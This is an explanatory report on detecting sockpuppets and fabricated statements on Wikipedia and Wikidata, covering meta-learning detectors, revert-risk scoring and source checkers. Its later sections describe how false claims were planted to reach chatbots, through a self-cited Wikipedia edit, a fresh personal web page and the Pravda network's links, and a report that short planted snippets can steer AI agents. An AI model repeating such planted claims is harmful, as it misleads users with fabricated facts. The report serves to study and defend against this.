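### Learning an operator from one account

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) built a separate model for each investigation. They collected 23,610 investigations and used the 13,549 that had enough edits. For comparison, they used other people's edits to the same articles in the same period, aiming for two for every sockpuppet edit. Each model's only inputs were the article's title and the edit summary, the short note in which an editor describes a change.

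For each investigation, the researchers trained the model on the account with the most edits, then tested whether it could identify the edits of the other sockpuppets. This is a fairer test than training on a mixture of the operator's accounts, because nobody knows at the start of a real case which accounts belong together. An operator may write long summaries from one account and terse ones from another, and a model trained on both has already learned both styles. Raszewski and De Kock present this as a break with earlier work, including the 77-case study by Solorio and colleagues, but that study had also trained on the suspected operator's comments and tested on the sockpuppet's. Both tests are still easier than a real case in one way, because the researchers knew the verdicts when they chose which account to train on.

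One account rarely provides enough text to train a model from scratch. Raszewski and De Kock therefore used Reptile, a form of meta-learning, which means using many past tasks to find a good starting point for new ones. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written here as θ. Reptile repeats four steps:

1. Pick a past investigation and make a copy of the current model.
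2. Train the copy on that investigation for five small steps, which changes its parameters to θ′.
3. Move the original a fifth of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ).
4. Discard the copy and go on to another investigation.

If a parameter is 1.0 in the original and 1.5 in the trained copy, the original moves to 1.1. Over thousands of investigations, changes that suit only one operator tend to cancel out, while changes that help with most operators add up. The resulting model is already roughly suited to most operators and can learn a new operator's habits quickly.

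Raszewski and De Kock ran this loop on 12,194 investigations and tested the result on the other 1,355. They compared it with simpler approaches:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.5% | 50.1% | 40.3% |
| Simple classifier using RoBERTa | 59.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| Fuller model, trained only on the one account | 59.7% | 69.9% | 60.1% |
| Same model, first trained on all past cases merged | 51.5% | 74.8% | 57.5% |
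| Same model, prepared with Reptile | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Best possible score with these data | 95.4% | 81.7% | 86.5% |

The figures are averages over investigations, so the F1 column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two. Reptile raised precision by almost ten percentage points over the same model without it but made no significant difference to recall, so it wrongly flagged fewer accounts while catching about as many sockpuppets. Merging the past cases into one training set, as earlier studies had done, gave lower precision than no preparation at all. Perhaps the model learned what sockpuppets in general look like and then adapted poorly to one operator.

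In investigations with only 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits, Reptile's AUC was 0.79, about the same as in larger ones. About a quarter of the edits had no summary, and a model given only summaries can't distinguish between those edits, so the best possible score is below 100%. Nearly two-thirds of the edits without summaries came from sockpuppets. In one investigation where the operator usually left the summary empty, Reptile raised the AUC only from 0.52 to 0.54.

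All these scores are for single edits, and they imply that the best model flagged between a sixth and a fifth of other people's edits. Combining its judgments across all of an account's edits, as Solorio and colleagues did with comments, might give better results, but Raszewski and De Kock did not test that. They concluded that their method could not replace human investigators but might be useful as extra evidence in an open case.

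### What past verdicts leave out

The Wikipedia studies all treat past verdicts or blocks as correct. As in the tests of hoax detectors, some of the supposedly innocent examples are probably undiscovered cases, and the studies count a model as wrong when it flags them. Administrators may also have blocked two colleagues who work in the same office and hold the same opinion, mistaking them for one operator, and the studies would count a model as right if it made the same mistake.

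Verdicts can also change. The Signpost's *Admin desysopped* (2007) reported that the administrator account Runcorn was one of many belonging to the same person. After a related case in December 2005, administrators had unblocked some of the accounts and let them continue editing. Researchers who copied the labels in 2006 might have counted some of that person's accounts as honest.

Missing cases are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Operators who never aroused suspicion are absent from the known cases, just as undiscovered hoaxes are absent from lists of known ones. The data also contain few wrongly accused editors. Raszewski and De Kock could not easily collect rejected cases, because Wikipedia does not archive them together, so their comparison group consists of people who edited the same articles. An accused editor probably looks more like a sockpuppet than these people do, and would be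 easier to accuse falsely. The 105 rejected cases in the larger 2013 collection are therefore especially valuable.

### Screening everyone or only suspects

A detector that does well in these tests could still be useless for screening the whole of Wikipedia, because most accounts are honest. Suppose that 1% of accounts are sockpuppets, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. Among 10,000 accounts:

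- 100 are sockpuppets, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts are sockpuppets, so precision is about 15%. In a test set that was half sockpuppets, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. The 15% figure assumes that 1% of all accounts are sockpuppets, but nobody knows the true share. If 1% is about right, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest accounts for at least half of the accounts it flags to be sockpuppets.

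The best model in Mielinytė and Ross's comparison had a precision of 89.3% on their balanced data. If only 1% of the data were sockpuppets, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 8%. Wrongful blocks may cause newcomers to leave, and the researchers warned that the model would lead to many such blocks if used alone.

Matching accounts in pairs also produces many false links when there are many accounts to compare. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so a program that wrongly linked one in a thousand unrelated pairs would produce about 50,000 false links. Pair matching works when someone already has a suspect and a short list of other accounts to compare.

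The odds that an account is a sockpuppet are much higher in an investigation, because someone has already noticed something suspicious. In the 623-case collection, administrators had confirmed 305 of the 410 real investigations, or about three in four. If 750 of 1,000 accused accounts are sockpuppets, the same detector will correctly flag 675 and wrongly flag about 13, for a precision of 98%. Precision would be lower if accused editors are easier to mistake for sockpuppets. Negative results would be much less reliable, because 75 of the roughly 312 accounts the detector cleared, almost a quarter, would be sockpuppets. The detector could therefore support a suspicion, but its negative results should not be used to clear anyone.

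Wikimedia's researchers built a prototype tool called SimilarEditors. For a given account, it lists others that have edited similar pages in a similar pattern, and a checkuser then judges whether one operator runs them. The researchers had paused its deployment as of July 2023.

They also wanted to avoid exposing legitimate second accounts, which some editors keep secret for their safety. Governments have imprisoned people for editing Wikipedia. Raszewski and De Kock acknowledge that they built in no safeguard against such exposure, so a program like theirs could link a dissident's private account to a public one as easily as it links two sockpuppets. This seems a strong reason to restrict such tools to people who already have a duty of confidentiality.

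### AI-written text

Most of the habits that Solorio and colleagues looked for would disappear if an operator had a chatbot rewrite every comment, since chatbots capitalise "I" and put spaces after full stops. Even before chatbots, experiments had found that programs became much worse at identifying authors when volunteers disguised their style. AI removes almost all the effort of keeping up such a disguise by hand.

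It could also cause false accusations. Two honest editors who use the same chatbot to polish their English may start to sound alike, and a program trained on older comments, or a human investigator, could wrongly conclude from the chatbot's style that one person wrote both editors' comments.

Raszewski and De Kock did not test their model on AI-rewritten text, which they name as future work. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests whether detectors can tell that a machine wrote a passage, which is a different question. A useful experiment would take confirmed cases from before 2022, have a current AI model rewrite the comments and summaries of only the smaller accounts, and measure how far precision and recall fall. It would also run honest editors' text through the same AI model to measure how often they are falsely accused.

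Evidence from behaviour should remain more reliable than evidence from writing style, because rewriting a comment does not change its page or posting time. In the first study by Solorio and colleagues, adding the hour and weekday of each comment raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.72 on 49 cases. An AI agent that chose its own pages and times could weaken this evidence too. Investigators would then depend more on CheckUser data, which only a few volunteers can see.

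## Tests of edit screening and source checking

Two other defences, edit screening and source checking, don't require knowing who is behind an account. Edit screening estimates how likely each new edit is to be bad, so that volunteers can look at the most suspect ones first. It can run on every edit, but it mostly finds vandalism. Source checking compares a statement with the reference attached to it. This can expose a careful fabrication, but a person or a program has to read the sources.

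### How a revert-risk score works

A revert-risk score estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that editors will revert (undo) an edit. Developers train a program on many past edits, each labelled as reverted or not. Nobody has to add these labels by hand, because the edit history already shows which edits were reverted. The program learns which combinations of facts, such as the words that changed and the age of the account, usually led to a revert.

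*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind trained on 47 languages. It outperformed ORES, the older scoring system Wikipedia was using. According to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, developers planned to give patrollers, the volunteers who look through recent changes, a filter based on such scores, with a single level at 0.95.

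A lower threshold catches more bad edits but also flags more good ones. An analysis of about 3.4 million edits to the German Wikipedia, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, found that a threshold of 0.56 would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted, or roughly half a million edits in thirteen months.

A program that reverts edits by itself needs a much lower false positive rate than one that only alerts patrollers, who can ignore a false alarm. Wikimedia's Automoderator is one such program, and its developers put its false positive rate at about 1%, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Its source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* shows that it skips newly created pages, so it would have skipped the edit that created the article on Jar'Edo Wens.

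### A language model for screening Wikidata

Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to read. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) reports that a classifier could catch 89% of vandalism while cutting patrollers' work by 98%. This work led to the ORES model for Wikidata, which relies mainly on facts about the editor and the edit, plus a few simple content checks, such as whether somebody changed a date of birth.

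*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* presents a replacement called Graph2Text, which also takes account of what the edit says. An edit to Wikidata is hard for a language model to interpret because it consists largely of code numbers. Graph2Text deals with this in four steps:

1. It compares the item before and after the edit and lists everything the editor added, removed or changed.
2. It replaces the code numbers with English names and puts the type of change in front. If someone gives the bridge engineer a false father, the result is roughly "add: bridge engineer, father, duke".
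3. A multilingual version of BERT, which the researchers trained further on past Wikidata edits, scores each change. The system averages the scores if one edit contains several changes.
4. A second program combines this average with facts such as the age of the account and the time since the item's previous edit, and produces the final score.

The same model can therefore judge both a family relationship and a description written in Swedish. About 9% of the code numbers had no English name, so the system replaced them with "unknown". The system did not cover changes to qualifiers, which add details such as dates to a statement, or to ranks, which editors use to mark a statement as deprecated.

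The paper's main example is a 2017 edit to Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria that listed "Despacito" as the national anthem. According to the paper, this edit caused Siri's wrong answer, which early news reports had not clearly explained.

The researchers collected edits that people made through Wikidata's own website between September 2021 and September 2023. They kept all the reverted edits and a sample of the others, for a total of 4.8 million. They trained the system on the first 21 months and tested it on the last three, which contained about 645,000 edits. Testing on later edits is closer to real use than testing on a random selection, because a working system always judges edits made after its training.

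The table gives each method's AUC for ranking reverted edits above unreverted ones. The other columns give the share of all edits that patrollers would have to review, starting with the highest-scoring, to find 99% or 90% of the reverted ones.

| Method | AUC | Edits to review to find 99% | Edits to review to find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all logged-out editors | 0.760 | 100% | 100% |
| ORES | 0.859 | 55% | 12% |
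| Only facts about the edit and editor | 0.880 | 45% | 11% |
| Only the content of the edit | 0.876 | 40% | 18% |
| Graph2Text | 0.924 | 29% | 9% |

Compared with ORES, Graph2Text nearly halves the reviewing needed to find almost all bad edits. For patrollers content to find 90% of them, it cuts the share of edits they must review by only three percentage points. These review figures are probably a little optimistic, because at the test set's revert rate of 6.2% they imply higher AUCs for both systems than the paper reports. Reverted edits are also rarer on the live site than in this sample, so a larger share of the flagged edits there would be good.

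Reverts are an imperfect guide to which edits are bad, so the researchers also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 of the test edits. Graph2Text again did better than ORES, with an AUC of 0.932 against 0.885. But the researchers left out the 245 edits that the editor was unsure about. An edit adding a plausible but invented father would probably have been among these, so the test may have excluded the kind of edit that a deliberate fabricator makes.

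Graph2Text flags edits by logged-out users 4.4 times as often as edits by registered users, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. Some of the difference between the two groups of users is justified because logged-out users make more bad edits. Using content alone lowered Graph2Text's ratio to 2.1 but also reduced its accuracy. Graph2Text also improved on ORES more for English text than for other languages, although vandalism in other languages lasts more than twice as long on Wikidata.

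Wikimedia's engineers put Graph2Text into service in November 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* records that their first version had an AUC of 0.899 on the expert's edits, mainly because it did not look up the name of the edited item. After corrections, it scored about 0.934, matching the researchers' own version. Since July 2026, the public has been able to follow a live stream of scores for Wikidata edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*.

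### Why screening misses careful fabrications

A model trained on reverts learns to detect the kinds of bad edits that past editors noticed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits that add a father to someone's entry are fabricated. Editors revert the five that name cartoon characters but overlook the 15 that name plausible noblemen, so those 15 are labelled as good in the training data. The model then learns to rate edits that name a plausible nobleman as unlikely to be bad, and a larger training set would not help if editors kept overlooking the same kind of edit.

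The figures in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* fit this explanation but don't prove it. Editors had reverted 35% of removals and 29% of changes to existing content, but only 11% of additions. Most additions are surely honest. But a removal or change also affects something an earlier editor cared about, while a new statement in an empty field, as an invented father usually is, may have nobody watching it.

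The researchers also excluded edit wars, in which editors repeatedly revert one another, because half of the reverted edits in an edit war may be honest attempts to remove vandalism. Edit wars and people's reverts of their own edits together made up 57.7% of all reverted edits. Excluding them was a sensible way to clean the data, but an operator who keeps restoring a false statement also causes an edit war. The model would therefore have been trained on few examples of the persistence that exposed the 4hgoat accounts.

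Facts about the account can also mislead the model. An old account with many harmless edits usually gets a lower score, and Zhemao and the later Woodard accounts had such histories. Graph2Text doesn't open references, so it can't verify whether the duke had a son.

### What references and edit histories can prove

A Wikipedia footnote doesn't show how much of the text it covers. One at the end of a paragraph may support the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Introductions often have no footnotes because the same facts should appear, with sources, further down. Many other claims need a citation but lack one, and *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) presents a program that finds such claims in ten languages.

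On Wikidata, a reference is a separate record linked to one or more statements. It may contain a web address, the name of a book or database, and the date someone consulted it. Wikidata can hold conflicting statements if each has a reference. *WDV* (2022) quotes Wikidata's guidelines, which describe it as "a secondary knowledge base that collects and links to references". A referenced statement therefore means that some source makes the claim, and users must still decide whether to believe that source.

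The edit history records which account added a statement, but not whether the editor read the source or whether anyone has checked the statement since. An edit that thousands of people have read and accepted looks the same in the history as one nobody has noticed.

The dates in an edit history can help expose a circular citation. If the claim about the duke appeared on Wikipedia in March and the local history website published it in June, Wikipedia cannot have got it from that page. The website may have copied Wikipedia, or both may have used an older book. An editor who finds no such book has good reason to distrust the citation.

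### How often references support Wikidata statements

In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) sampled a random fifth of Wikidata, about 196 million statements, and found that 77% had at least one reference. Some of the rest, such as the statement that the sun is a star, did not need one.

They then examined 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages. Software checked those that pointed to suitable databases, and paid workers judged most of the others, five to a reference. About 92% of the references supported their statements, and 67% pointed to sources that the researchers classed as authoritative. The authoritative share ranged from 95% for Dutch references, many of which pointed to museums and archives, to about 43% for Swedish ones, many of which pointed to a Wikimedia database of monuments. The researchers judged authority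 by the type of author and publisher, so a museum's page would count as authoritative even if it contained a mistake.

Wikidata references that linked to the Wikipedia page from which someone had imported a statement supported it 98% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary web links and 26% for references that named a source without linking to the relevant page. The Wikipedia links were also the least independent references, because Wikipedia is Wikidata's sister project.

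A single reference can also be attached to many statements, and one that credits the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, was attached to more than 700,000. The study checked references rather than statements, so its 92% does not mean that 92% of referenced statements have good support.

Amaral and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a reference was relevant without reading the source. It was right 94% of the time, but a program that labeled every reference relevant would have been right about 92% of the time.

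*ProVe* describes a tool that reads the sources cited in Wikidata. It turns a Wikidata statement into a sentence, selects the most relevant passages from the cited page, and uses a language model to judge whether each passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. It then combines these judgments into a verdict on the reference. On pages with plenty of text, the verdict was correct 87.5% of the time. A reviewer of *ProVe* pointed out that nobody had tested whether the tool took editors less effort than checking the source themselves. King's Knowledge Graph Lab's *ProVe* project offers a working version.

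A tool like this can confirm only that the page contains the claim. The blog post by Emilia Dering's supposed granddaughter would support a statement that Dering was a poet, even though Dering never existed.

### How often citations support Wikipedia's text

Wikipedia's citations did less well in a more detailed test. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, split sentences from 1,485 English biographies into single claims and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare them with the sources. In the 256 articles in their main analysis, the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body, and the body did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introduction.

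These claims may still be true. The researchers could use only sources freely available online, so a claim that came from a book might fail if the sentence also cited a web page. The support might also be in a source cited in the next sentence. On 160 claims that people had also judged, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate.

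Programs also have difficulty gathering evidence spread across a source. When one sentence was enough to support a claim, the best basic search method ranked it in the top five results 92% of the time. When the evidence consisted of three sentences, the top five included only 66% of them on average. An automatic checker could easily report, wrongly, that a source does not support a claim when the support is scattered over several paragraphs.

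A source checker is poor at detecting hoaxes because so many honest claims also fail its check. Suppose that 1,000 cited claims include 10 deliberate inventions, and that a checker flags all 10 along with 26.5% of the honest claims, the rate Walden and colleagues found. It would flag about 262 honest claims, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be inventions. Editors might still want to fix the other citations, but they would need a way to decide which flagged claims to check first.

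Wiki Education uses Pangram to detect AI-written text. When its staff reviewed the 178 flagged articles in 2025, most of the edits they had to undo looked acceptable until they opened the sources. Checking an AI-written article took them far longer than researching and writing one would have.

Since the second half of 2025, the organisation has run participants' edits through Pangram almost immediately. This produced 1,406 alerts in the first six months, 314 of them for live articles. Only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, although the earlier trend had suggested about 25%. Training and warning emails probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and some participants may have learned to avoid detection. The alerts seem fairly reliable for ordinary prose, since Pangram classed all the student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release as human.

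When an alert flags text in a live article, Wiki Education removes the text and asks the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim. Contributors who can do this may put the text back. The same test would work on a suspected hoaxer, and it does not require proof of who or what wrote the text.

*AI Source Verification*, by Alaexis, describes a volunteer's tool that other Wikipedia editors can use. An editor clicks on a footnote, and a language model checks whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.

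### Three pages, one source

Even if every citation supports its claim, the sources may not be independent. Suppose a local history website, a family tree and a newspaper's travel section all name the duke as the engineer's father. A checker that examines each page separately will find three supporting sources. But if the family tree and the newspaper both copied the website, the claim has only one independent source.

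The difference can be large. Say that an editor initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a page of this kind is five times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent page multiplies the odds by five:

- One page gives odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%.
- Three independent pages give odds of 125 to 9, or about 93%.
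- One page and two copies of it still give about 36%.

If the website had copied the claim from Wikipedia, none of the three pages would be evidence for it, and the editor should go back to 10%.

A shared unusual mistake or footnote often reveals copying. Publication dates show which page came first, though websites can change or omit them. An editor should ask where each page got the claim and count each origin only once.

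Automatic measures of quality can only partly check sources. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for scoring how richly Wikidata describes an item, ignores references that only record an import from another Wikimedia project. It also counts how many different references an item has, so attaching the same one to every statement earns a lower score. But the website, the family tree and the newspaper would still count as three different references.

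### What reaches developers who use the data

Wikipedia and Wikidata give every saved version of a page a revision identifier, a number that anyone can use to retrieve that version. A developer who stores the number can look up who made the edit and whether somebody has since reverted it. For Wikidata, the developer needs only this number to request a revert-risk score.

The history also gives the page's age, which is useful mainly for very new pages. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, editors tagged nearly all the hoaxes within a month, so waiting a month before including a page would keep most of them out of a dataset. Waiting longer helps much less, because the hoaxes that remain can last for years.

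Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data feeds to AI companies, asked for the Wikidata model and has arranged to attach the model's score to each record. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, the score is optional, and a record still goes out if the scoring service does not respond in time. A missing score therefore does not mean the edit is safe. The score also applies to a single edit, not to the whole item. If someone adds the wrong father to a person's item on Monday and someone else corrects a spelling on Tuesday, Tuesday's record could have a low risk score and still contain the wrong father.

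Developers often reduce articles to plain prose before training a language model on them. This removes footnotes, "citation needed" tags and banners warning that an article may be a hoax, so an unsourced claim such as "The engineer was the son of a duke" looks the same as one with three good sources. Developers lose similar information when they copy only the item, property and value from Wikidata, without the references and ranks, or copy a family tree without WikiTree's labels for people who never existed.

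A model trained on text stripped of its footnotes and warnings cannot recover them, though a system that retrieves the live page can still read them. Developers could avoid part of the problem by storing the revision identifier with each text. Just before training, they could then check whether editors had deleted the page or reverted that version since the snapshot.

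## Observations of public chatbots

Anyone can ask a chatbot about a false entry and save the answer, but few people have published such tests for false statements on wikis. One of the clearest published tests relies on a single question.

### An invented card-game champion

In late April 2026 Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, revealed on his blog that he had falsely presented himself as the world champion of 6 nimmt!, a German card game from 1994. He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release written by a language model about his supposed victory in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the championship to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only his own site. Setting up this circular citation took him about twenty minutes.

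Stoner asked "a few LLMs" who the world champion was and posted three screenshots of the replies. He doesn't name the chatbots in his text, and they appear only in the screenshots. He also doesn't say in the text when or how often he asked, or whether any chatbot answered correctly. Even if he showed every attempt, the trick's true success rate could be as low as 37%, since at that rate three attempts would all succeed about 5% of the time. If he left out failures, it could be lower still.

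The screenshots are better evidence of how the claim reached the chatbots. People who discussed them online noticed that a chatbot had cited the Wikipedia article, so it had probably retrieved the page. Stoner also believed that the chatbots gave the claim more weight because Wikipedia and the press release agreed. He may be right, but he didn't ask any chatbot the question when only one of the two sources was available.

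He chose 6 nimmt! because few web pages discuss it and, as far as he knew, it had no world championship, so his paragraph would not have to compete with a true answer. He seems to have been wrong about the championship. A commenter pointed to a May 2025 interview on the blog of the game's publisher, Amigo, about a world championship, and Martin Hardekopf of Germany reportedly won the title in both 2024 and 2025. The chatbots may have missed a real champion because the pages about him were mostly in German.

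One chatbot offered to explain how players qualify for what it called a "surprisingly serious tournament circuit". A commenter called this pure hallucination, since not even Stoner's press release had such details. But the real championship reportedly has national qualifying rounds, so the chatbot could have been combining a true fact about the tournament with a false one about its winner.

How long the paragraph lasted is unclear. Stoner wrote that it had been on Wikipedia since early 2025, which would be more than a year, while another account gives two and a half months. The shorter figure would fit if he had written 2025 by mistake for 2026. Anyone citing the case can check the exact date in the article's edit history. The date affects how many snapshots contain the paragraph, and so how plausible it is that models have learned it in training, which Stoner predicted but didn't test.

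Editors removed the paragraph within minutes of his blog post. They needed no new evidence, because a press release on the claimant's own website was already too weak a source.

Stoner suggested a filter that might have caught it sooner: developers or Wikipedia's editors could look for recent additions that cite a single outside source whose domain was registered at about the same time. This seems worth trying, since both dates are easy to check. However, the filter would also flag an honest paragraph about a new museum with a new website, and an operator could avoid it by buying an old domain.

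### Getting the same result without a wiki

False claims may be able to reach chatbots without Wikipedia. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were all repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Despite the title of Schneier's post, a day is too short for the article to have reached the chatbots through training, so they must have retrieved it.

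Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. After Germain added "this is not satire", the chatbots seemed to treat the article as more serious for a while. This is worrying because the only new evidence was a denial from the person making the claim.

Simon Willison, a programmer, had done something similar in September 2024, when he used a blog post and a YouTube caption to name a humpback whale in a Californian harbour Teresa T. He recalled in SEJeff's *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, an online discussion of Stoner's post, that for a few weeks any chatbot with web search would confidently give the whale that name. The whale had no other name, so the answer was hardly false. But another participant found that Google was now mixing up the two stunts and returning the claim that Willison had named the whale as a way to create a "championship that doesn't exist", so the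 discussion had itself become the source of a false claim.

A new web page can be enough to get a false claim into a chatbot's answer when little else online addresses the question. A Wikipedia edit might make the claim spread faster or further. Search engines index Wikipedia closely but may take longer to index a new domain. The 6 nimmt! article also comes up when people ask about the game in general, so the false champion could appear in answers to questions Stoner never thought of, whereas Germain tested a question that was almost the title of his article. A chatbot may also give Wikipedia more weight than a stranger's website.

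The two stunts can't settle this because they also differ in topic, wording and date, and probably in chatbot version. A proper comparison would use many similar invented facts, each on its own new website. A random half would also get a paragraph on Wikipedia. The researchers would ask several chatbots about every fact, before and after publication, and compare the two halves.

Suppose chatbots repeated 60% of the facts that appeared only on websites and 80% of those that also appeared on Wikipedia. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the researchers would need about 80 facts in each group. Asking about one fact 80 times would not be a substitute, because the answers would all depend on the same few search results. The study would therefore require vandalizing Wikipedia about 80 times, which is a good reason not to run it on the live encyclopedia.

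*All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words* quotes a 404 Media report on a study in which user-written snippets as short as 13 words were often enough to manipulate the AI agents behind tools such as ChatGPT. According to the report, brands could easily plant such snippets on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a harder target than Reddit, though, because an editor can remove a sentence praising a mattress for lack of a source, while the same sentence in a Reddit comment is acceptable as somebody's opinion.

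### Links to the Pravda network

Many more cases involve Russian propaganda, though most of the evidence consists of links rather than chatbots' answers. The Pravda network is made up of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news, much of it machine-translated. In March 2025 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, and the Finnish company CheckFirst looked for traces of the network on Wikipedia, in chatbots and on the social network X. They published the results in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

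CheckFirst used Wikipedia's programming interface (API) to collect articles that linked to the network. It found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths of the links were on the Russian Wikipedia (922) or the Ukrainian one (580). The English Wikipedia had 133, and the Bashkir and Tatar editions, in two minority languages of Russia, had more than 20 each. Editors added links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

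These numbers are serious for anyone who maintains Wikipedia's sources. The links lead readers to propaganda sites that look like news outlets and may republish sanctioned Russian state media. But the researchers counted links, not false statements. Many of the Ukrainian articles documented Russian military losses, which the Kremlin is unlikely to want to publicize, and an editor listing those losses may have cited an unfamiliar news site without knowing who ran it.

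The same report also covers Community Notes, the corrections that users can attach to misleading posts on X. The researchers examined 153 notes that linked to the network and found that most did so to debunk it. About 70 explicitly called the material fake.

DFRLab suspected coordination because articles in several languages contained overlapping biographical material and activity rose in certain months. But volunteers often translate articles along with their footnotes, and heavier fighting also leads to more edits about the war. The report doesn't include an analysis of the accounts that added the links. Wikipedia's edit histories could show whether a few accounts added most of them, and a sockpuppet investigation could sensibly start with those accounts.

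The chatbot part of the study was much smaller. The researchers tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity would warn users about material from the network. None did, even when they listed reports exposing the network among their sources. Gemini, for example, repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected an initiative on military aid to Ukraine. DFRLab calls the chatbot check a "simple test" and doesn't give the number of questions or answers, so readers can't calculate a rate.

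The wording of the questions matters a lot. A chatbot that describes a propaganda site's contents when asked about the site should add a warning, but it hasn't necessarily been misled. It is worse if the site turns up in answers to unrelated questions. In one case DFRLab mentions, an analyst asked ChatGPT for a statistic about transgender people and got a link to news-pravda.com.

None of this establishes that the chatbots got the network's material through Wikipedia. A chatbot with web search can find the network's own pages, of which CheckFirst later reported collecting more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. The domains don't match well either. Most of the Wikipedia links pointed to crimea-news.com, an early site in the network, whereas the chatbot answers that DFRLab published showed material from news-pravda.com.

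DFRLab explains why Wikipedia matters by citing the training data of GPT-3. Wikipedia made up about 3% of that data, and Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages, made up 60%. If the network's articles got into a model's training data, they could easily have come through a collection like Common Crawl, independently of Wikipedia. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, before the links multiplied.

The partners' summaries make stronger claims than the study. The Atlantic Council presents the exposure of Western chatbot users to pro-Kremlin messages as a "direct consequence" of the network's presence on Wikipedia and in chatbots' sources. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* states that the network "succeeds" at polluting language models and Wikipedia. The links support such a claim about Wikipedia, but for language models the study has only some troubling answers and no measure of how common they are.

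DFRLab also cites an audit published the same month by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. According to DFRLab, the audit found that popular AI tools had "incorporated millions of records" from the network. That figure is hard to verify because people outside an AI company can count how many answers repeat a false claim, but can't see how many articles a model has absorbed. Millions of articles on the web could produce thousands of bad answers or almost none, depending on what people ask and what else a search finds.

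Wikipedia's editors could help test whether the network's claims reach chatbots through Wikipedia as they clean up links to the network. Researchers would first list claims for which a Wikipedia article cites the network, then list similar claims that the network has published but that have never appeared on Wikipedia. They would ask chatbots neutral questions about both lists and save every link in the answers. Editors would then correct the articles, and the researchers would ask the questions again. If the claims had reached chatbots through Wikipedia, answers about the first list should improve more than answers about the second. This test would work only for chatbots that search the web.

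### How quickly an error appears and disappears

Timing a chatbot's errors requires its answers from before a false edit, while the edit was live, and after the revert. None of these demonstrations provides all three. Germain's article reports that a new web page reached several chatbots within 24 hours. Stoner doesn't report when a chatbot first named him champion, or when the last one stopped.

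The closest case is the false report of Sam Altman's death on 12 August 2026, although it appeared in Google's information panel rather than in a chatbot's answer. A screenshot of the panel with the false date was posted online about two hours after the first revert. The date was gone by 20:19 UTC, almost ten hours after that revert, according to Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026). If the screenshot was taken just before it was posted, the panel kept showing the false date for between two and ten hours after the revert.

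Even this range may not measure how long Google took to notice a correction, because people kept vandalising the article. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026) reports 22 changes to the article that day, compared with five in the whole previous month. Volunteers took between one and 43 minutes to undo the malicious ones, and Google could have copied the article while any of them was still live. Tech Brew's *Boeing's coin-sized headache* (2026) says only that the panel was wrong for a "brief, unknown period of time".

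Administrators ended the vandalism by restricting the article to accounts that were at least four days old and had made at least ten edits. This stops someone who creates a new account for each edit, but not an operator who has prepared accounts in advance.

Publicity makes it even harder to measure how fast chatbots drop an error. On the day of Schneier's post, one of his readers asked Grok about hot-dog-eating journalists. Grok called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, explained the stunt and mentioned Schneier's blog. After Stoner's confession, someone asked Claude Opus 4.7 Stoner's question and got a link to the blog post and a warning about a possible hoax. Both chatbots had found an article explaining that the claim was false. An ordinary revert removes the claim from one page but produces no such article. Any copies on other websites stay up, and a search engine finds nothing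 that contradicts them. Famous hoaxes are therefore likely to make chatbots look better at recovering from errors than they usually are.

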